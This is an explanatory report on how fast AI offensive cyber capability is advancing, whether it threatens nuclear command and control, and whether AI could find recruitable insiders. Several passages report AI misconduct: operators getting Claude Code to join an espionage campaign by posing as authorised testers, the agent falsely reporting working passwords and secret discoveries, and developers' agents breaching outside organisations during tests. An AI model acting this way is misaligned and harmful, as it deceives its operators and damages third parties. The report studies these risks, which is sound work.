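The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model,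 Opus 4.6.

AISI also has an industrial range called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on a control system. Mythos Preview failed this range in April. It got stuck in the office-style computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain some of the improvement from three to six, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

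Neither range had security staff or software for detecting intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

Other outside testers told Anthropic they had found similar limits. An early version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. But Anthropic writes that the model found no new exploit when they asked it to escape a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

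A criminal gang that attacks a hundred companies can tolerate failing at seventy of them, even if the victims notice, but a spy who wants to stay inside one network for years can't risk being noticed. The ranges don't measure how well models can stay hidden, because the models had no reason to avoid detection.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year at the first rate, and nearly six times as long at the second.

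Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether this is a new, faster trend or a single jump. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals. Lyptus calculated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups used different tasks and AISI required more reliable success, so the direction they agree on is better supported than either group's exact numbers.

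These estimates rest partly on guesses, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test is too easy to show how far the newest models can go. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep the results comparable over time, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

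The tasks are also self-contained. In each one, the model has to break into a small system that AISI has prepared, and it can usually tell whether it has succeeded. A model that can do tasks twice as long can't necessarily do twice as much of a real operation, where attackers spend some of the time getting hold of the equipment or waiting for an employee to make a mistake.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

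On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. In February, as a precaution, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the next level down, High.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. One is to find flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working zero-day exploits for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. A model reaches the lower High level if it removes existing obstacles to running cyber operations on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

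This threshold goes well beyond what AISI's ranges measured in the spring, because it requires success against protected targets. If Astra meets it, the lack of defenders in those tests matters less. But OpenAI judged its own model, and a company can apply a safety level before it is certain that a model has reached that level. The definition also doesn't mention systems that the attacker can't reach or whose software the attacker has never seen. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests of this kind, and OpenAI gives only a small group access to its full abilities.

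AI developers' agents have broken into real systems by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

### What state groups have done with AI

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published one of the first accounts of state hackers using language models. They named groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which had used the models to translate, write scripts, draft deceptive emails and research their targets. A group linked to Russian military intelligence had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. A competent person with a search engine could have done these tasks more slowly, and Microsoft saw no new kind of attack.

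Google similarly concluded in January 2025, after studying how such groups used its Gemini models, that AI helped them work faster and on more targets but didn't give them new abilities. By that November, this had changed slightly. Google described malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. While running, the malware queried a language model for commands, then used them to collect documents. Google has also reported its first evidence of hackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, according to a summary on the aggregator Feedbagel. Criminals also develop zero-day exploits, so this report alone doesn't show that a state has used AI to do so.

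AI companies can see only how their own models are used. A state that runs a model on its own computers, or hides who is paying for an account, won't appear in their reports. The published cases are therefore a minimum count, and they probably over-represent careless groups.

The most detailed case is a spying campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to take part by presenting the work as authorised security testing. They used it to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. Only a small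 number of the intrusions succeeded.

The 80 to 90% figure describes only the quantity of work the agent did. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking into it. The agent mostly ran security tools that anyone can download. It sometimes made false claims, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these false claims an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

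Security researchers raised doubts about the report soon after it appeared. Anthropic hadn't named the victims or published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies would need to look for the same intruders. Some critics also questioned whether the agent had done much that existing automated tools couldn't. Anthropic could see the group's conversations with the model, so its account of how the operators worked is probably sound. It had less direct knowledge of what happened on the victims' networks, and outsiders can't check the success rate or the share of work done by AI.

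The September 2025 campaign also used models much weaker than Mythos Preview or Astra. A group that repeated it with a current model might need fewer people and get into more of its targets. It would still have thirty organisations to choose from, most of them connected to the internet, and could move on from any it failed to get into.

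## Do these results carry over to nuclear command and control?

These results carry over in part. American weapon systems contain many ordinary software flaws, and AI would probably find more of them in any nuclear command software that an attacker managed to copy and run. But nobody has published a test of AI on such software. The known attacks on well-protected systems also required inside knowledge, physical access and rehearsal, which faster programming doesn't provide.

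### Official reviews of American systems

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* in January 2013. The report concluded that the United States couldn't be confident its critical military computers would work under attack by the most capable states. The Pentagon's own test teams had often beaten military systems with tools that anyone could download. For nuclear forces, the board mainly found that nobody knew how well they would withstand a sophisticated cyber attack, because the armed forces regularly checked nuclear systems for reliability but hadn't assessed most of them from end to end against one.

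Two months later General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that he knew of no significant weakness in American nuclear command and control, though he favoured a full review. When a senator asked whether Russia and China could protect their own nuclear weapons from a cyber attack, he said he didn't know.

The most detailed public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It draws on Pentagon test reports from 2012 to 2017. Testers with fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of weak passwords and unencrypted communications. CyberScoop reports that they found flaws serious enough to endanger a mission in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full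 control within a day. *GAO*, a summary by the military communications association AFCEA, mentions a system that kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders", presumably people who can get physically close to the equipment.

The tests probably missed a lot. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. In one case the testers weren't allowed to attack the contractor's company network, although the weapon system used it. The tests generally left out industrial control equipment and devices with no internet connection, both of which matter for nuclear forces.

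However, the systems were still in development, so engineers may have repaired the flaws before the systems entered service. Some programme officials also complained that the testers got more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and NSA officials dismissed this, arguing that a real enemy has more time and money than a test team. Their answer is convincing for an aircraft that thousands of people maintain and many countries buy, but less so for a nuclear command system, where an enemy might spend years without obtaining the documents that the testers received on the first day. GAO didn't name the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them served nuclear forces.

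Later reviews found slow progress. Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* reports that a GAO follow-up in March 2021 found some contracts had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none. In June 2026 GAO (2026) warned that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how closely the Pentagon's testing office could oversee weapons programmes. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, said in September that the department had put off maintaining them for three decades "to our detriment", according to MeriTalk's *Stanton Calls for Weapon-System Mindset to Improve Cyber Readiness*.

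An attacker doesn't need AI to guess a weak password, but AI reduces the work of searching for weaknesses. The reviews are evidence that military systems can be as carelessly secured as civilian ones, and that the Pentagon has often learned of a weakness only when somebody looked for it.

### New software and more suppliers

Modernisation will put much more software into the nuclear command system. Sentinel, the missile that will replace the land-based Minuteman III, comes with new command and control equipment and ground systems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts progress on Sentinel's software at 1 to 25% as of January 2026, so most of the code an attacker would study doesn't exist yet. GAO also found that the Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, so a commercial component engineers choose at the start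 could be badly out of date by the time crews use it.

Weapon systems contain a lot of commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws, so the results on OpenSSL, Linux and other public code apply most directly to these parts. An attacker can search a public component for as long as they like without accessing a military network. They then need to learn which version the military system contains and find a way to reach it. Once the military learns of the flaw, fixing it may take a long time. Lawfare's *Summary* of the 2018 GAO report explains that complex weapon systems are much harder to patch than ordinary software because an error can have catastrophic physical consequences.

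Attackers can also reach thousands of organisations at once through a shared supplier. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. About 18,000 organisations installed it, including the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The department said that the code had reached only its business networks. If that is right, separating those networks from the more sensitive ones worked.

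Shared computing platforms raise a similar problem. According to International Business Times UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked Three Years After Leaders Boasted*, Reuters reported in November 2026 that hackers had breached Cloud One, where the US Air Force runs applications ranging from payroll to air defence. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the breach, and nobody has established that the hackers reached any of the military applications.

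Testing cannot prove that a system this large has no flaws, because testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Computer scientists have proved mathematically that some small programs, including an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code, do what their specifications require. Nobody has done this for anything like a network of more than 200 systems from different decades.

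One small fault can cut contact with many nuclear missiles. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at a base in Wyoming lost contact with fifty Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the land-based force, for nearly an hour. The Air Force traced the failure to a badly installed circuit card in one underground computer. Officials said that a backup, an airborne command post, could still have launched the missiles.

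Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2017 that President Barack Obama had then ordered investigators to keep looking for similar problems. According to Blair, they found a vulnerability that could have allowed a cyber attack to disable Minuteman missiles and that nobody had noticed for many years. The Air Force corrected it. Blair relied on officials he didn't name, and the investigation remains secret. If he was right, this case is the best public evidence that a serious vulnerability can remain in a nuclear command system for years.

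### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

In June 2026 a report spread that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into most of the classified systems of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command within hours. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, and Cyber Command is the military headquarters for cyber operations. General Joshua Rudd leads both, and most versions of the story say The Economist quoted him.

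The words come from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 11 June he told the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and said that he had heard this from Rudd. He didn't say whose systems they were. Rudd was not among the hearing's four witnesses, so the claim rests on Warner's one-sentence summary of what the general had told him. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing for mandatory government testing requirements for advanced models before their release.

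The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June, and about a week later it went viral as news that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said it would be a mistake to read the line literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Tom's Hardware repeats his opinion as an established fact about the test.

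In the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that it had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

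There isn't enough public evidence to establish what happened. Nobody has said which systems the testers chose, whether any served nuclear forces, whether security staff were trying to stop the model, or what access it started with. The starting access matters more than the number of hours. If the testers gave Mythos the source code or a login inside the network, the result resembles what it had already done with Firefox and on the simulated company networks. If it started outside a classified network and got in by itself, it did something that no published test has shown. The official's account fits the first possibility better, but doesn't rule out the second.

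Even in the cautious version, AI quickly found flaws in some of the country's most closely guarded networks, which should worry the owners of those systems. Other states may soon be able to run similar searches. More than 100 security specialists told the US government that month that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

### Three obstacles for an attacker

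Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, have written in *Foreign Affairs* about what AI will mean for nuclear deterrence and discussed the subject on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and control. He thinks vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, but he sees three large obstacles to such operations.

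Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected that any state has. Some parts are barely digital, and the networks include several separate links that use different frequencies and software. A flaw in one link therefore doesn't give access to the next, and an attacker who wants to stop an order has to block every route at about the same time.

This protection depends on the links really being different. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in airlines, hospitals and banks that had little in common except that product. Part of the variety in the American nuclear system is an unplanned result of its age, and modernisation could remove it if the new radios, satellites and command posts share commercial components.

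The next obstacle Winter-Levy identifies is that the attacker would probably need lasting access. Nobody knows when a crisis will come, so the intruder has to get in early and stay hidden, perhaps for years. If the defenders find the intrusion, they may interpret it as preparation for a nuclear attack and respond accordingly. That risk should deter a cautious government, but it makes a reckless one more dangerous because it might attempt the intrusion anyway.

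In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water and transport organisations, many of which have small security teams and machines connected to the internet. A nuclear command network would be harder to stay in, but defenders can't assume they would notice an intruder within months.

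The last of the three is rehearsal. An attacker can't try out malicious software on the real command network, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. They have to test it on a model of the network instead. The model is only as accurate as their knowledge of a very secret system, so they might not discover a mistake until they attack.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A state planning to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces would need near certainty that no launch order could get through. Winter-Levy points out that a cyber attack that only delayed the response might also be useful, because it would give the attacker more time to find submarines and mobile missiles. But a planner counting on a twenty-minute delay would still need to know that it wouldn't last only five. An attacker who only wants to cause confusion needs much less rehearsal.

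### Air gaps, old machines and secret code

Air gaps have failed before, including on American military networks. In 2008 malicious software got into the classified network of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, after someone put an infected memory stick into a military laptop. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, later called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. The clean-up took more than a year. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed what, if anything, the intruders obtained.

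Even after getting software into an isolated network, an attacker usually can't send it new instructions or see what it has found. This limits AI in particular, because the most capable models run in data centres and can't direct an attack across an air gap. An attacker could put a smaller model into the malicious software itself, but it would be less capable and wouldn't run on a computer from the 1970s. The attacker would probably have to make most of the decisions beforehand and build them into the software.

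An old computer system is probably harder to reach than a modern one, but easier to exploit once somebody has reached it. An Air Force officer responsible for one of the ageing message systems argued in 2019 that nobody can hack a machine that has no internet address. Having no address does shut out most hackers. But someone still has to maintain the machine, find spare parts for it and load data into it, and each of these jobs brings people and equipment to it. Old software also tends to come from a time when programmers didn't expect attacks.

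Keeping the code secret helps the defenders, because even a model that can search closed-source programs needs a copy to work on. But the contractors who write and repair the software also have copies, and GAO's 2018 review didn't look at the security of their facilities in any depth. A foreign intelligence service that couldn't get into a launch centre might find it easier to steal the software from the company that maintains it, then search it for flaws at home with no risk of setting off an alarm.

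### What past operations required

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-documented attack on a protected nuclear site. At Natanz in Iran, it damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Independent analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

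The program used four Windows zero-days, unusually many for the time. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers took about six months to write it. A current AI system might greatly shorten that part of the work. But according to the newspaper's account, planning began in 2006, and most of the years that followed were spent on other tasks. The attackers had to learn exactly how the Iranians had arranged their equipment. They tested the program on centrifuges of the same design, some of which Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. Natanz had an air gap, so the program had to travel on portable drives. Researchers traced the earliest infections to a handful of Iranian companies, including suppliers of industrial equipment.

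Stuxnet therefore supports both sides. It crossed an air gap and deceived the operators of a secret nuclear plant for months. But it took years of work by states that had obtained the same type of machines the plant used, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried and failed to attack North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with a version of Stuxnet, at about the same time as the attack on Iran. The developers had a working program, but American agents couldn't get it to the core machines because the country was so secretive and its communications so isolated, and a better exploit wouldn't have helped. The operation is the closest public case to an attack on a nuclear command system.

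The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, in February 2022 was much easier because the hackers could target a commercial supplier without entering a military network. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, they disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the company's satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces also used. Western governments blamed Russia. The hackers entered through a badly configured remote-access device in the part of the network that manages customers' modems, then sent the modems destructive commands. A Ukrainian official first spoke of a huge loss in communications, but later explained that the satellite link had mainly been a backup and that the army still had other links. The attack exploited the kind of supplier weakness that critics of modernisation fear, but the spare links limited the damage.

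The evidence on North Korean missiles is harder to interpret. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme in 2014. Most test flights of one missile, the Musudan, failed in 2016. Sabotage could explain the failures, but several missile specialists thought bad engineering was a better explanation. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested missiles that used a different engine and could reach the United States. The US government may not have known how many of the failures it had caused. A government that can't measure the effect of its sabotage in peacetime would have even less reason to rely on it in a nuclear war.

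Cyber operations also supported the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Officials told Recorded Future News in early 2026 that Cyber Command had disrupted Iranian air defences by attacking a separate military system connected to them, so the operators did not have to break into the fortified sites. Iran fired no surface-to-air missiles at the bombers, but it isn't possible to tell how much the cyber attack contributed, because the bombers were stealth aircraft and Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences. The operation suggests that a state might attack a well-protected command system through a less protected system that it depends on.

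Public cases give a distorted picture, because the most successful intrusions may never become known and governments rarely admit failures. Still, none of the known operations stopped a state from controlling its nuclear weapons.

### Which obstacles AI lowers

AI reduces the labour that cyber operations require. Stuxnet's core developers spent months on the kinds of tasks that models now do in hours or days, at least on modern software. A state with a small cyber force could attempt operations that used to require a large one, and a large force could prepare attacks on many suppliers and supporting systems at once.

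AI also makes unfamiliar code easier to understand. Few people know the processors and programming languages of the 1970s, and a secret program has no public community discussing its flaws. A model can work through such code and explain it to an operator who has never seen anything like it. There is little published evidence for this, but the scarcity of specialists has probably protected some old systems, and that protection is weakening.

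A model can't supply missing information about how a particular country has set up its command posts, though it can infer from public documents how a typical one might work. It may also give a wrong answer confidently. An attacker preparing for a war can't check such answers by trying them, as the operators of the Chinese spying campaign could with Claude's false passwords.

AI doesn't give attackers physical access either, and it doesn't solve the problem of rehearsal. It may help them build a simulation of the target faster, but it can't show that the simulation matches the real system.

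AI therefore most helps attackers who already have a copy of the software and a way to deliver an exploit. Attackers who have neither must obtain both, and the people who work on the system, including contractors, have them.

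## Could AI pick out the people most likely to be recruited?

AI can collect scattered facts about a person and sometimes match an anonymous account to a real name, for a few dollars each time. The evidence that it can tell who would betray an employer is much weaker. Even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag loyal people, because very few people with access would agree to help a foreign state.

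### The argument and who makes it

People who work on protected systems leave records of what they post, buy and sign up for, and some of these records suggest resentment or strain. Intelligence officers could never read them all for a workforce of thousands, but a language model could. An adversary could then rank the workforce and approach only the most promising recruits.

The blogger pimpale applies this idea to nuclear command in one sentence of *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a long essay on whether AI-assisted research could let the United States or China destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack in the 2030s. In the part on cyber vulnerabilities, pimpale writes that AI could also help with espionage, for example by finding "potentially disgruntled ex-employees at contractors who could be turned". The essay offers no evidence for this.

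Former employees would be useful to an attacker only for their knowledge of how a system is set up and how its crews work. A model can't supply that knowledge, although it goes out of date. To carry an exploit across an air gap, an adversary would need a current employee, because former employees no longer have access to the building.

In *The New Insider Threat*, a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, Fox (2024) argues that outsiders could use advertising data to find vulnerable people in the armed forces. She writes about commercial data in general and doesn't test an AI system. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested AI's ability to work out who is behind an anonymous account. They warn that hostile groups could identify important employees and befriend them online to exploit them later, but they didn't study military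 staff or recruitment.

### Buying lists of service members

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) at Duke University tested how easily a foreign buyer could get such information about American military personnel. They contacted twelve American brokers and bought eight datasets from three of them. They bought three of the datasets using a web address ending in .asia and an internet connection in Singapore.

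The team bought 49,999 records for about $10,300, at $0.12 to $0.32 each. Every record named a person, and some included their health conditions, religion or credit rating. Two brokers refused to sell because the team wasn't a verified company. Another said it would have to check the buyers' identity unless they paid by bank transfer, so the team paid that way and received the data.

Another cited price, $0.01 per record, came from one broker's quote for orders of at least 1.5 million records. That broker claimed to have email addresses for only 107,372 people on active duty, along with more than four million veterans, so an order that large would consist mostly of veterans. The records the team bought also included veterans, and 5,000 of the records were for relatives and friends of military personnel.

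The data may not have been very accurate. In one dataset of 4,951 supposed service members around Washington, 72% were Republicans and 51% were women. Sherman and colleagues compare this with surveys and official figures for the whole force, which put Republicans at 34% and women at about 17%. They suggest that the broker collected its data from one particular group of service members. It's also possible that many people on the list weren't in the armed forces at all. In the health dataset, one person was listed as having all 15 conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, which is very unlikely for anyone still serving.

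An adversary interested in nuclear command would also need to know who works on it. One dataset listed each person's branch or agency, sometimes in detail, but none of the fields the researchers describe shows who holds a security clearance or has nuclear duties. Staff sometimes reveal this themselves. Fox cites a 2021 investigation in which Bellingcat, a group that works from public sources, found that American soldiers had exposed nuclear weapons secrets in online flashcard apps.

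Phone location data could be more revealing than any of these lists. The advertising-fraud researcher Augustine Fou, in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, calls it the dangerous exception to the industry's poor accuracy and notes that it has exposed secret military bases. The Duke team found location data on sale but didn't buy any. One broker told them it wouldn't sell such data for the area around military sites.

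### The West Point study of advertising labels

Fox's data came from a spreadsheet that journalists found on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. It listed about 650,000 "audience segments" from 93 suppliers. A segment is a label for a group of people advertisers can pay to reach, such as new parents or people who want to buy a car. The Markup made the file public in *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023), which quotes a researcher who took it as evidence of what Xandr was selling in 2021. The list is therefore about five years old.

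Fox reviewed research on employees who had spied, leaked secrets or attacked colleagues. She sorted the factors linked to such acts in this research into three groups: personality and background, recent stress, and motive. She then searched the spreadsheet for labels that matched each factor, first by exact words and then by related terms, and looked through everything else that the suppliers of matching labels offered. She found at least one label for every factor and concluded that an outsider could combine these labels with labels for military and government workers to produce a list of potential insiders.

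However, Fox didn't produce such a list. She had only the names of the segments, not information about the people in them. She didn't identify or approach anyone, so the study can't show how many people with access to secrets belong to any segment, or whether the labels describe them accurately. Some of her examples cover people in Britain, Finland, Germany or Australia, and would be no use for finding Americans. She found no label for narcissism, so she used related ones.

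Combining the labels might also be difficult. A company that buys a segment often gets no names and can only show advertisements to the people in it. To build a list of individuals, an adversary would have to link segments from different suppliers to the same person and then find out who that person is. The Duke purchases are better evidence that an adversary could identify individuals, because they came with names and addresses, but they contained few of the psychological details Fox was looking for.

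Fox calls for research on how accurate the data are, and the existing results are discouraging. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 segments from 19 brokers and found that their quality varied greatly. Neumann later told The Record that such audiences were sometimes barely better than chance, and that their quality was no better in 2024 than eight years earlier. The chief privacy officer of Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, called his company's inferences "informed guesses". A former advertising executive who asked for her own file found that a broker had listed her as a single mother of two from Southeast Asia, although she is married and has no children or Asian ancestry.

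Brokers often make these mistakes about simple facts, such as whether someone has children, and they're unlikely to judge a person's state of mind more accurately. An AI system that ranked employees by such labels would repeat the errors, however good its reasoning.

### What language models can work out from text

A language model can read what people have written, so it doesn't have to rely on a broker's labels. Lermen and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on this. Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from online posts with high accuracy. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that extracts sensitive personal details from pseudonymous accounts, and reported 85 to 92% accuracy.

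Researchers can check a guess about someone's job or home town, but they can't easily check a guess about whether that person would betray an employer, because the person may not know until somebody asks. High accuracy in guessing jobs and home towns is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in guessing who would betray an employer.

People probably complain more freely under a false name, so an adversary would also want to connect anonymous accounts with real employees. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could do this on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They took 338 users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between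 $1 and $4.

They also searched in the other direction, from a known person to that person's account among about 89,000. One model summarised what each user had revealed, a similarity search picked the 100 closest accounts, and stronger models chose one and judged how likely it was to be right. When the researchers accepted only the most confident answers, so that 99% of them were correct, the system found the accounts of 45% of the 987 people. An older statistical method, designed for film ratings, found 0.1%.

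These people were easier to find than most. They had publicly linked their accounts, so they probably hadn't tried to hide, and each of them had an account to find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for people who want to stay anonymous. Their closest test of such people used transcripts of interviews about AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine and got two wrong. The researchers had no answer key, so they had to judge these matches themselves.

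People who write more online are also easier to identify. In another test, the system had to match users of a large film forum with their activity in smaller ones. With the threshold set so that 90% of its answers were right, it found 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Staff trained to say little about themselves online would presumably be closer to the 3%, though not everyone follows the training.

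Lermen and colleagues think the main change is cost, since a skilled investigator could have found most of the same clues. An intelligence service could always investigate one engineer thoroughly. At $1 to $4 per person, it could now run an automated search on 100,000 people for $100,000 to $400,000, which is very little for a state.

### Does grievance predict betrayal?

Grievance is probably a poor predictor on its own. The research that Fox reviews associates resentment and personal strain with insider acts, but it also indicates that personality traits lead to such acts only in combination with a grievance and a triggering event. Money or ideology is rarely the only motive. Fox writes that people with all the traits she looked for may never act against their employer.

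Prediction is difficult partly because much of this research starts with people who were caught. Even if most known spies had felt badly treated at work, a recruiter would still need to know what share of people who feel that way become spies. Most people who feel badly treated complain, change jobs or put up with it. Known cases may also be unrepresentative, since the insiders who were never caught could have been calmer and more careful.

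Even people who see someone every day can misjudge what that person will do. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, put hundreds of classified documents on the chat service Discord before his arrest in 2023. His colleagues had worried about him, but they feared he would become a mass shooter rather than leak documents.

Fox also cites earlier work suggesting that many insiders volunteer rather than being recruited. If so, a state that is easy to contact may gain more agents than one with a good list of likely recruits. She suggests that new technology may make it easier for people who already want to volunteer to do so, without making more people want to.

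Willingness also depends on the request and its timing. Someone who would hand over a maintenance manual for money might refuse to connect an unknown device to a missile-warning computer, and someone who would agree to a request during a divorce might refuse it a year later. A model trained on old posts would have to predict what a person would do for a particular stranger at a particular time, and it would have few confirmed cases to learn from.

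### Why most of the people flagged would refuse

Even if an adversary had a good test, the base rate (how common the trait is before anyone is tested) would still limit its value. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Imagine 100,000 people with security clearances, 50 of whom would agree to help a foreign state if asked. An AI system identifies 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

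| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would agree | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Would refuse | 4,998 | 94,952 | 99,950 |
| Total | 5,038 | 94,962 | 100,000 |

The system flags about 5,038 people, and only 40 of them (0.8%) would agree. The general formula for the share of flagged people who would agree is

share = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c is the proportion of willing people the test catches, and f is the proportion of unwilling people it wrongly flags. Here that gives (0.0005 × 0.8) / (0.0005 × 0.8 + 0.9995 × 0.05), or about 0.008. The false alarms dominate because the unwilling group is almost two thousand times larger than the willing one.

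This is still sixteen times better than choosing at random, where only 0.05% would agree. An adversary who approached flagged people at random would need about 87 attempts for an even chance of finding a willing person, compared with about 1,400 without the test. Fox argues that such a list would be worthwhile even if only one person in hundreds or thousands responded, a standard this test meets.

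But 86 of those 87 people might report the approach, and any report could expose an officer, a method or the whole operation. Fox calls the effort low-risk, which is true of buying the data but much less true of contacting the people. How much AI could reduce the risk of contacting them is a separate question.

For half of the flagged people to be willing, with the test still catching 80% of all willing people, the adversary would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.04%. It might try to do this by running a second test on the people the first one flagged. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would leave about 282 people, of whom 32 (11%) would agree. In practice the errors would probably overlap. For example, both tests could wrongly flag someone who jokes bitterly about work online.

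Lermen and colleagues report a result that seems to escape this problem, but it depends on an error rate that their experiment was too small to establish. They estimated that if only one in 10,000 of the people their matching system searched for had an account to find, it could still find about 9% of the real matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. That would require it to make a false match for only about one in a million of the people who had no account. The experiment included just 5,000 such people, and a single false match among them would have reduced the estimate from 90% to about 4%. The estimate therefore seems to depend on the system having made no false matches at its strictest setting, which is impressive in itself.

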